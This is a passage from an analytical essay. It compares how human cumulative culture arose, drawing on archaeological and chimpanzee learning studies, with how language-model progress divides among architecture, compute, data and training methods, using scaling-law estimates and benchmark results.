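Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of technique a group can keep. Real learners practise and correct their mistakes, so the exact numbers mean little, but a modest improvement in individuals can support a much richer culture. Having four learners per expert instead of two would also double that length. This fits Henrich's view that larger and better-connected populations accumulate knowledge faster. Harvard Magazine reports his example from Polynesia and Oceania, where islands with more people had more sophisticated fishing tools.

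The feedback between brain size and culture has a start-up problem, because a larger brain has drawbacks and is of limited use until there is a lot to learn. Henrich suggests that living on the ground helped human ancestors overcome this problem by freeing their hands and making it easier to watch others and find discarded tools. He acknowledges that this part of the account is speculative.

Henrich argues that brains grew in response to culture, and cites as evidence European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. They often could not find food or make suitable clothes where local people had lived for thousands of years. This is good evidence that people with modern brains depend on knowledge passed down from earlier generations, but they would depend on it whatever had made their brains grow.

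### The archaeological record

In the record, changes in brain size, tools and social life are spread over more than three million years. If a single recent mutation had created the human mind, they might all have happened at about the same time.

| Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Oldest known stone tools |
| From 2 million years ago | Most of the growth in brain size |
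| 1.75 million years ago | Tools flaked on both sides, such as hand-axes |
| 600,000 years ago | Toolmaking becomes much more complex |
| By 400,000 years ago | Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears |
| By 300,000 years ago | Anatomically modern humans |
| Within the last 12,000 years | Farming |
| About 5,000 years ago | Writing |

The date of 600,000 years comes from Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool and compared them with chimpanzee tools, the work of inexperienced people and random flaking, which show how complex a tool can be without cumulative culture. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that early toolmaking took one to six steps, no more than the comparison cases. Toolmaking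 took four to seven steps between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that.

Anatomically modern humans lived without farming for about 96% of their history. Farming and writing did not need a new gene for intelligence. Children from every human population can learn to read, although some populations separated tens of thousands of years before writing existed. A late genetic change therefore cannot explain the most recent and most visible part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

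The record is still compatible with an earlier threshold in individual ability. Accumulation can look slow for a long time after it becomes possible. If human knowledge had doubled every 30,000 years, it would have grown about a thousandfold in 300,000 years, with half of the total added in the last 30,000. The long delay before farming fits the idea that people first had to become good enough learners and then build up knowledge from almost nothing. Changes in climate and population could also have affected the timing.

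The dates are also a problem for Henrich, because brains began their main growth more than a million years before Paige and Perreault's first clear sign of cumulative culture, and *Homo erectus* already had a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Key answers that simpler socially learned skills could have driven selection much earlier, and that genes and culture have been feeding back on each other for more than two million years. Consistent with this, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of early stone tools long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make them. Early skills with wood or hides would also have left little trace. But Key describes several of the proposed feedback loops as conjecture, so the evidence better supports culture driving the later growth of the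 brain than starting it.

### What chimpanzees learn from one another

Some researchers doubt that apes can copy a skill they could not have invented themselves. They think an ape that sees others feeding at a termite mound learns that the mound is worth investigating, then works out the method on its own. If they are right, chimpanzee traditions contain only what individual chimpanzees can reinvent.

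van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and put the ball inside. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, although about 75 balls lay nearby. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch.

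Over two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill. All 14 had been close by for at least nine successful attempts. One female, Rachel, succeeded after nine, while another, Renate, was present for 406 and never did. The team analysed whether the order in which chimpanzees learned matched how often each had watched, using the formula:

relative speed of learning = 1 + *s* × number of solutions watched

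Their lowest plausible value for *s* was 0.461, so a chimpanzee that had watched ten solutions would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others what they have failed to invent themselves, but it is less clear what they copied. The team demonstrated only one solution, so some chimpanzees may have learned only that the ball and drawer mattered. The researchers also moved the box to the edge of the enclosure for the second phase and handed out the food themselves, which could have made the task easier. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* describes a separate experiment in which four chimpanzees failed to learn that skill by watching.

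Chimpanzees may also be slow to replace a method that already works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that learned a laborious way to get a reward and then saw a more efficient one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, some chimpanzees that had been dipping a tube into a drink began to suck through it after watching another do so. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees copy a better method only when they are dissatisfied with their own. That would slow the accumulation of culture even if they could copy well.

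### Apes in human homes

Raising a chimpanzee in a human family tests whether access to culture is enough for it to acquire much of what a child does. WGBH's *what are the planets real talking chimps and gorillas saying* (2017) describes an early test in which the Kelloggs raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their son Donald for nine months. Gua developed faster than Donald on most tests and learned to respond to phrases such as "Get down!", but never spoke. Donald began to imitate Gua's food calls.

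Speech is an unfair test of apes' capacity for language, because they have great difficulty producing its sounds. Later projects therefore used sign language or symbols, with disputed results. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* describes Washoe and four other chimpanzees as using signs in ways that paralleled children's. But *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports an almost unanimous view that Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee that lived with a human family, did not acquire even simple syntax.

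The strongest results come from Kanzi, the bonobo in the language project described earlier. According to linguisticdiscovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?*, he learned symbols and spoken English by observation and responded correctly to 74% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 65% for the two-year-old child in the project. However, Kanzi was eight years old, and the child was only beginning to learn.

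*Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (Schoenemann, 2022) re-examined the evidence that Kanzi, a bonobo, understood word order. The evidence came from 40 requests in reversible pairs, and the original researchers judged 31 of his responses correct. Critics called the scoring generous, but Schoenemann found that Kanzi did far better than chance. Kanzi had trouble with requests that named two objects, which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to limited memory. *Order but no Structure in Bonobo English* (Truswell) instead attributes this trouble to an inability to group words into larger units.

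Human rearing also improves imitation in apes, but not to the level of young children. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) describes a test of simple, familiar actions on objects. Apes without human rearing failed to copy most of the actions, while human-reared apes copied many. Children aged two and a half were still almost twice as accurate as the human-reared apes. In the experiments Subiaul reviews, apes had the most trouble with new actions and with gestures that involve no object, which are important for learning complex tools and language.

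These projects make it very unlikely that chimpanzees lack human culture merely because nobody has offered it to them, although they involved only a few animals and no human household can give a chimpanzee everything in a child's life. The brain had to change before anyone could learn so much from others. A chimpanzee's difficulties with copying new actions, combining words and remembering sequences would each limit what it could learn. The experiments do not show how much the brain had to change, and the copying calculation suggests that the change could have been modest.

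### Arguments from culture

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that symbolic language and cumulative technology are two "zero-to-one" differences between humans and chimpanzees. A species can acquire each from nothing only once, but can improve both indefinitely. Vinding thinks most of the resulting leap happened between early and modern humans, and attributes it more to networks of people than to individual brains.

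The archaeological dates support Vinding's account of the leap in achievement, but the human-reared apes show that a difference between individual brains made it possible. The starting point for accumulated culture may also have been above zero. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument that some wild chimpanzee techniques, such as nut-cracking and honey extraction, have a cumulative history, although researchers have inferred this history, not observed it. Even if culture can start accumulating only once, that does not limit the size of later gains from some other change.

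Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes a related argument in terms of training data. Cannell estimates that a human brain gets perhaps ten times the effective training compute of a chimpanzee's. A threefold larger brain and twice as long a period of learning would account for a factor of six, with changes in architecture supplying the rest. The more important change, in Cannell's view, was language, which gave each person a compressed version of what earlier people had experienced. One way to write the idea is:

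effective data per person = own experience × *N*^β

Here *N* is the number of people whose experience contributes, and β measures how well that experience reaches each learner. For a species that passes on almost nothing, β is close to zero. If β were 0.5, a hundredfold larger population would give each person ten times as much effective data. Cannell gives no value for β, but argues that even if effective data grew more slowly than the population, its growth would have transformed human learning.

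People in a larger population do not live proportionately longer, so the gain has to come from learning more in each hour. A short lesson can replace years of trial and error, as the manioc technique shows. But nobody has time to learn everything that a large society knows. Specialisation lets the society's total knowledge keep growing long after what each member knows has stopped keeping pace.

Evidence from human-reared apes also limits what Cannell's argument can explain. Kanzi heard English from infancy and understood some of it, but could learn only a small part of the knowledge that English carries. The amount of effective data therefore depends on the learner as well as the population. Cannell allows for this by describing a feedback loop in which larger brains, longer learning and language each made the others more useful.

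## Architecture against compute in language models

Engineers can train an old language model architecture with a modern amount of compute, or a new one with a small amount. These experiments help show how much of the improvement in language models came from architecture and how much from training compute. The two contributions are hard to separate, because the most important new architecture gave small models a modest advantage and large models a much bigger one.

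### Measuring a design in units of compute

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs 10^20 operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10.

Scaling laws make it possible to calculate the gain at any budget. Suppose that two methods follow these laws, where *C* and *C′* are their training budgets:

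old method: loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^−α

new method: loss = *E* + *a′* × *C′*^−α′

They reach the same loss when *a* × *C*^−α equals *a′* × *C′*^−α′. Solving for the new method's budget gives:

*C′* = (*a′* ÷ *a*)^(1/α′) × *C*^(α/α′)

The gain is *C* ÷ *C′*, so:

*f*(*C*) = (*a* ÷ *a′*)^(1/α′) × *C*^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents α and α′ are equal, the last term is always 1, so the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. The table shows two invented examples, both with *a* = 10 and α = 0.05. In the "equal exponents" column, *a′* is 9 and α′ is 0.05. In the other column, *a′* is 14.1 and α′ is 0.06.

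| Old method's budget (operations) | Gain, equal exponents | Gain, unequal exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 10^18 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 10^21 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 8.2 | 33 |

With equal exponents, the new method lowers the removable loss by only 10%, but the old method would need eight times as much compute to match it, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. With unequal exponents, the new method is no better than the old one at 10^15 operations and worse below that, so someone who tested it only on very small models would reject it. A method whose gain changes with the amount of compute is a scale-dependent improvement.

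The formula assumes that both methods have the same floor, *E*. If the old method had a higher floor, it could not reach some losses with any amount of compute, and the gain at those losses would be undefined.

### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or a word of training data counts for more each year:

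effective parameters = parameters × e^(*g* × years)

The formula for data is similar but has its own growth rate. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a reduction in required compute of about 22,000-fold.

Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so compute still contributed more. Ho's group also estimated that, on average, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the fall in prediction error, and better algorithms for 5–40%. "Algorithms" here covers everything that makes training more efficient, including cleaner data, so architecture's share is smaller.

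Ho and colleagues call the figure of 22,000 a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. Their preferred formula assumes that a given year's methods help equally at every scale. Versions they tested with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well. The historical data therefore cannot show whether the gains depended on scale, partly because the models with the newest methods were usually also the largest.

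### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain in experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped one component at a time in a small modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, for an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
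|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how a unit responds to its total input | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Keeps signals within a stable range | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05 |

Going from a typical design of the early 2010s to the modern one gave a combined gain of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

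Gundlach's team calculated a gain of 7.9 for small models from curves fitted to many models, while individual training runs give 5.9. Both figures are far below 22,000. Including estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text and one further architecture raises the total to only about 76.

### How attention differs from recurrence

The main language model design of the early 2010s was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and updates a store of numbers, called its state, after each token. The state has a fixed size, and everything the network retains about earlier text has to fit in it.

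The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaces this process with attention. For each token, an attention layer does the following:

1. It computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives each of them a relevance score.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values according to these weights and passes on the result.

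If a name appeared 500 tokens ago, attention can retrieve it in a single step. An LSTM has to carry the name through 500 updates. If each update preserved 99% of the information, only 0.7% would remain at the end. An LSTM's adjustable gates can protect some details much better than this, but it has limited room for such details.

This difference could explain why Transformers benefit more from scale. A small model mostly learns common words and short phrases, which it can predict from the last few tokens. Once a model has learned these, reducing its errors further depends more on using distant text, which attention makes easier. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes the Transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts.

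Attention also suits modern chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point out that a recurrent network must process tokens one after another, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. This shortens training and makes very large training runs more practical, but it does not reduce the number of operations, so it does not count towards the compute-equivalent gain. The drawback is that attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

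### The gap between LSTMs and Transformers

To see how the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They estimated the loss that no model could remove as 1.9, and fitted the rest as follows:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

The next table shows the gain calculated from these values. The largest Transformer needed roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so all rows below the first are extrapolations.

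| Budget (operations) | LSTM's removable loss | Transformer's removable loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 1.83 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 340 |

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. By contrast, an early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. The refinements made since 2017 therefore seem to give roughly the same gain at every scale, and attention accounts for most of the growth.

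The difference in loss between the two designs stays at about 0.6 throughout the table. Closing that gap takes more compute at larger scales because each further reduction in loss requires more compute than the last. Moving from an LSTM at 10^16 operations to a Transformer at 10^22 lowers the loss by 2.6, of which about 0.56 comes from the architecture and the rest from compute, whichever change comes first. Architecture's share is about a fifth, within the 5–40% that Ho's group gives for all algorithms. A gain of 340 and a share of one fifth can therefore describe the same improvement.

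### How to divide compute between parameters and data

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

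DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data. Kaplan's group was wrong partly because it used small models and left some parameters out of its count.

The Chinchilla rule improves how compute is allocated without changing the architecture, but its gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann's scaling law to calculate the loss under each rule, and from that the gain. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations, 3.4 times at 10^22 and 18 times at 10^24. Ho's group similarly estimated a gain of two to four times for the largest models of its time. Epoch AI, the research institute behind that work, equates this to 8 to 16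 months of algorithmic progress.

These figures measure how inefficient it is to follow Kaplan's rule exactly. Developers may not have done so, and many never published how they chose their models' sizes.

### The total of 3,360 and its weaknesses

Gundlach's team extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its estimate of a typical notable model's compute budget in 2023, and found a 3,360-fold total gain. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and rebalancing parameters and data a factor of 3.7. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from improvements that the team treats as equally useful at every scale.

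The factor of 352 is for a Transformer trained under Kaplan's rule, so the full gain from the Transformer and the better rule is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. This is much larger than you would expect from the last row of the table, because the table starts from the LSTM's budget. For a historical total, it makes more sense to start from the Transformer's budget and calculate how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match it. Using the fitted curve for the early-style Transformer, the LSTM would have needed about 1,400 times as much, close to the team's figure.

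Most of this progress disappears at small amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The total differs between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes a gain of 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, which comes from the first version. For the period up to 2023, a conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The qualitative result did not change in the revision, but the total is sensitive to small changes in the analysis.

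The total is uncertain mainly because the extrapolation is so long. The target budget is about 65,000 times that of the largest Transformer in the experiments. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The narrow error bars on the fitted exponents do not capture this uncertainty, because they are based on the assumption that the curves stay straight far beyond the data.

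The comparison may also have understated what LSTMs can do. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Small choices can matter a lot. In one test, the LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when the team removed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The team also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, which limits how well it can learn long-range connections, whereas the Transformers had no such restriction within their 128-token texts.

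Gundlach's team tested LSTMs with one and two layers, and those with two performed worse. The team also tuned the learning rate of each design separately. Because the texts were short, very long contexts cannot explain the gap in these experiments. The short texts could also have put the Transformer at a disadvantage, since attention should help most with long ones.

The comparison with Ho's group also mismatches the dates. Gundlach and colleagues describe 22,000-fold as the gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a 6.5-fold shortfall, but Ho's figure starts in 2014. If the compute needed halved every eight months for 11 years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the gap closer to 28-fold. Some of the gap could reflect better data, which Gundlach's total leaves out, and some could be an error in Ho's estimate. Gundlach's team cites an argument that Ho's method overstates progress about tenfold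 because it mixes the effects of new algorithms with those of larger budgets.

The choice of reference also affects the apparent speed of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep the same modern design and only train it with more compute, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to a standard Transformer. A steady trend in algorithmic progress can therefore be partly a by-product of growing compute.

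### Does the pattern hold for other improvements?

Sanderson's group also divides algorithms into those that help at every scale and those that mainly help at large scale. The group estimates the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. In one comparison, a small Transformer matched or beat the best earlier system using 3.3 × 10^18 operations instead of 7.7 × 10^19, about a 23-fold gain. In another, a larger Transformer matched an earlier system with about one fiftieth of the compute. Gundlach's team estimates a similar gain, 77-fold, at 2017 compute budgets, although for a different task.

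The group then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for the same number of steps.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

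Multi-query attention shares keys and values to save memory, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model less efficient but had little effect on the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their classification. However, the table also contains evidence against it, because the improvements that supposedly work at every scale lost much of their value when the model doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half.

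Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the results are inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, so by the group's own definition their gains should be at least 1. These experiments add little to the evidence for scale dependence, which comes mainly from Gundlach's comparison and research into mixture-of-experts models.

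### Mixture-of-experts models

In a standard Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design brings a constant twofold gain. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain over standard models increased with the compute budget and as each token used a smaller share of the experts. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token.

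The researchers tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a standard model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needed more than seven times as much compute. This is strong evidence for a large gain in a model of practical size. The claim that the gain keeps growing still depends on the fitted formula, because one pair of models cannot confirm it.

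Other estimates of the gain vary widely. Forethought, a research organisation, cites an estimate of a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 operations. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues from theory that, under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged, so the gain would stay roughly constant as compute grows.

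Using a gain of 7 instead of 2 would have raised the total that Gundlach's team calculated from 3,360 to about 11,800, but this would overstate progress up to 2023, since Tian's design came later and gains do not simply multiply. The larger gain still suggests that the Transformer is not the only architecture whose advantage grows with scale. Operation counts also leave out the memory that Tian's design needs, because the computer has to hold all 17.5 billion parameters even though it uses only a few at a time.

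### Architectures in 2026

Many newer designs combine attention with other ways of handling earlier text. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrids as mainstream. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Like an LSTM, a Gated DeltaNet layer updates a state of fixed size, so the design brings back a form of recurrence alongside attention. In OLMo 3, an open model, three out of four layers restrict attention to nearby tokens.

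Developers may adopt hybrids partly because they handle long texts with less computation, so wide adoption doesn't prove that hybrids have a better exponent. Wang and colleagues built a public platform that tests proposed designs at five compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, because a comparison at a single budget can mislead. They also note that companies rarely publish the ideas they abandoned, so outsiders don't know how many promising designs failed at scale.

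Chen and colleagues provide the clearest recent example of a design with a better scaling exponent. They divide a Transformer into an opening block, a core and a closing block, and run the core more times later in training, so the model becomes deeper as it learns. Models tend to learn simple patterns first, so the extra depth comes when the model is learning more complex ones. The researchers tuned each design separately to make the comparison fair.

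| Change to a standard Transformer | Gain at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|
| Rescale signals between blocks and add back the opening block's output | 1.25 |
| Also repeat the same core more often as training goes on | 1.36 |
| Also add new cores with their own parameters as training goes on | 1.55 |

All three gains grow with compute. A growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest compute budget used in the fits, matched the predicted curve. Its gain over a standard Transformer was 1.8, and Chen and colleagues project 2.7 at 10^25 operations. The gain would rise by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled.

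The same model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with about one twentieth of the compute. The new architecture accounts for a factor of only 1.8, so most of the reduction must come from other improvements, such as better data. In these results the change in architecture did affect the exponent, contrary to the common view that it never does, but the effect was small compared with that of the Transformer's arrival.

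### Tiny models on ARC-AGI

A few very small models seem to show that clever design can replace scale altogether. The best-known examples were tested on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has only 27 million parameters, and its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Inspired by the brain, they gave it two linked modules, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed work. The model proposes an answer, then refines it over several rounds by feeding its working state back in. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this more than doubled the score of an ordinary Transformer of the same size. But the two modules and the rounds of refinement were added together, so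 the comparison could not show which of them helped.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* separated them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first confirmed that the model worked, with a score of 32% on hidden puzzles. It then changed one part at a time:

- An ordinary Transformer of the same size, in place of the two modules, scored within about 5 percentage points, although it used less compute.
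- One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Training with refinement improved the first answer by more than 15 points, even when the model did no refining during the test.
- A model trained only on the example pairs from the test puzzles still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set.

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed little. Refinement is still partly architectural, because it adds a feedback connection, but this is much simpler than what the developers had emphasised. Training on the test puzzles' examples is legitimate, since they do not include the answers the model has to produce. However, the model therefore learns each puzzle separately. Its only input is a grid and a label for the puzzle, so it cannot be used on a puzzle whose label was missing from its training.

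*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than most large language models of the time. It also beat HRM despite being smaller and simpler, which is further evidence that the hierarchy was unnecessary.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public copy of TRM that scored 40%. The model reached this score by solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and taking a vote. It scored 29% with a single attempt and zero when given the wrong puzzle label. The first round of recursion produced 94% of the final score, so the model was not reasoning through a long chain of steps at test time.

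Recursion matters more on some other puzzles. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained several designs on the same data. Their own 13.6-million-parameter model combines the settings that worked best. The ARC-AGI-1 scores in the table are for two attempts per puzzle.

| Puzzle | No recursion | HRM | TRM | Shakhvalieva's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
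| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |

A Sudoku or maze solver has to apply the same few rules many times, which suits a network that repeats one block. The models in this table also differ in training, which can matter as much as design. On arithmetic puzzles with unfamiliar answers, Shakhvalieva's model scored 71% or 18% depending on which of its repeated steps received error signals, even though the same number of steps received them in both cases. On ARC-AGI-2, *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) found that suitable synthetic training puzzles made the largest difference.

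Large models have since moved far ahead on these benchmarks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining several models scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The small models are still cheaper. HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, compared with $11.40 for the combined system. But the small models have to train on each set of puzzles, while a large language model can attempt a new puzzle from the examples in its prompt.

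The results of recursion are less clear in general language models. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a recursive model with one billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train and is competitive on reasoning tests with open models two to seven times its size. Its developers trained it on questions paired with answers instead of ordinary text, so the design may not be the reason for its success.

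## Data and training methods as sources of AI progress

Training data makes the designs of some other models hard to judge, as it does with HRM-Text. Across generations of language models, developers have changed training data and methods as well as architecture and size. Neither better training text nor a second stage of training, in which models attempt problems with checkable answers, counts as new architecture or greater scale.

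### Old and new models on old and new data

An experiment from September 2026 measured the contributions of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public text corpus and one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings). The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2. The researchers trained models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora, using between 10^17 and 10^19 operations per run.

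The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger share of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would most improve a model. The researchers compared the corpora by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss depends on the test text and would not have been a fair measure.

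| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 operations | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The researchers concluded that data and model improvements are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. But if the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44 times, while the annual rate for both together implies only 15 times. This may be partly because the same rise in score can correspond to different amounts of compute at different levels of performance. Updating both the model and the data gave little more improvement than updating the data alone.

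The figure of 3.7 probably understates the value of work on models. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which Gundlach's team found to be the largest gain. Much of the later work also made larger training runs possible without making small ones more efficient. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down too much to finish. A method that prevents these problems may have no measurable benefit at 10^19 operations, even if a run a thousand times larger would fail without it.

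Data quality may matter less in larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which tends to work worse than training on more text of lower average quality.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In this experiment, models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on OpenWebText. The Pile's material probably helps little with general multiple-choice questions, and a programming test might have ranked the two differently. The researchers also tuned mainly the learning rate, so the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars show.

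### How much "algorithmic progress" is data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is progress in data. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Its developers trained it on more text, including a great deal of artificially generated mathematics and code that resembles what the benchmarks test.

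In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the study that estimated a 22,000-fold gain, calls Millidge's argument the best one for this view. Ho thinks the strongest evidence comes from synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That saving of more than 30-fold doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it does less to explain how the best models improve.

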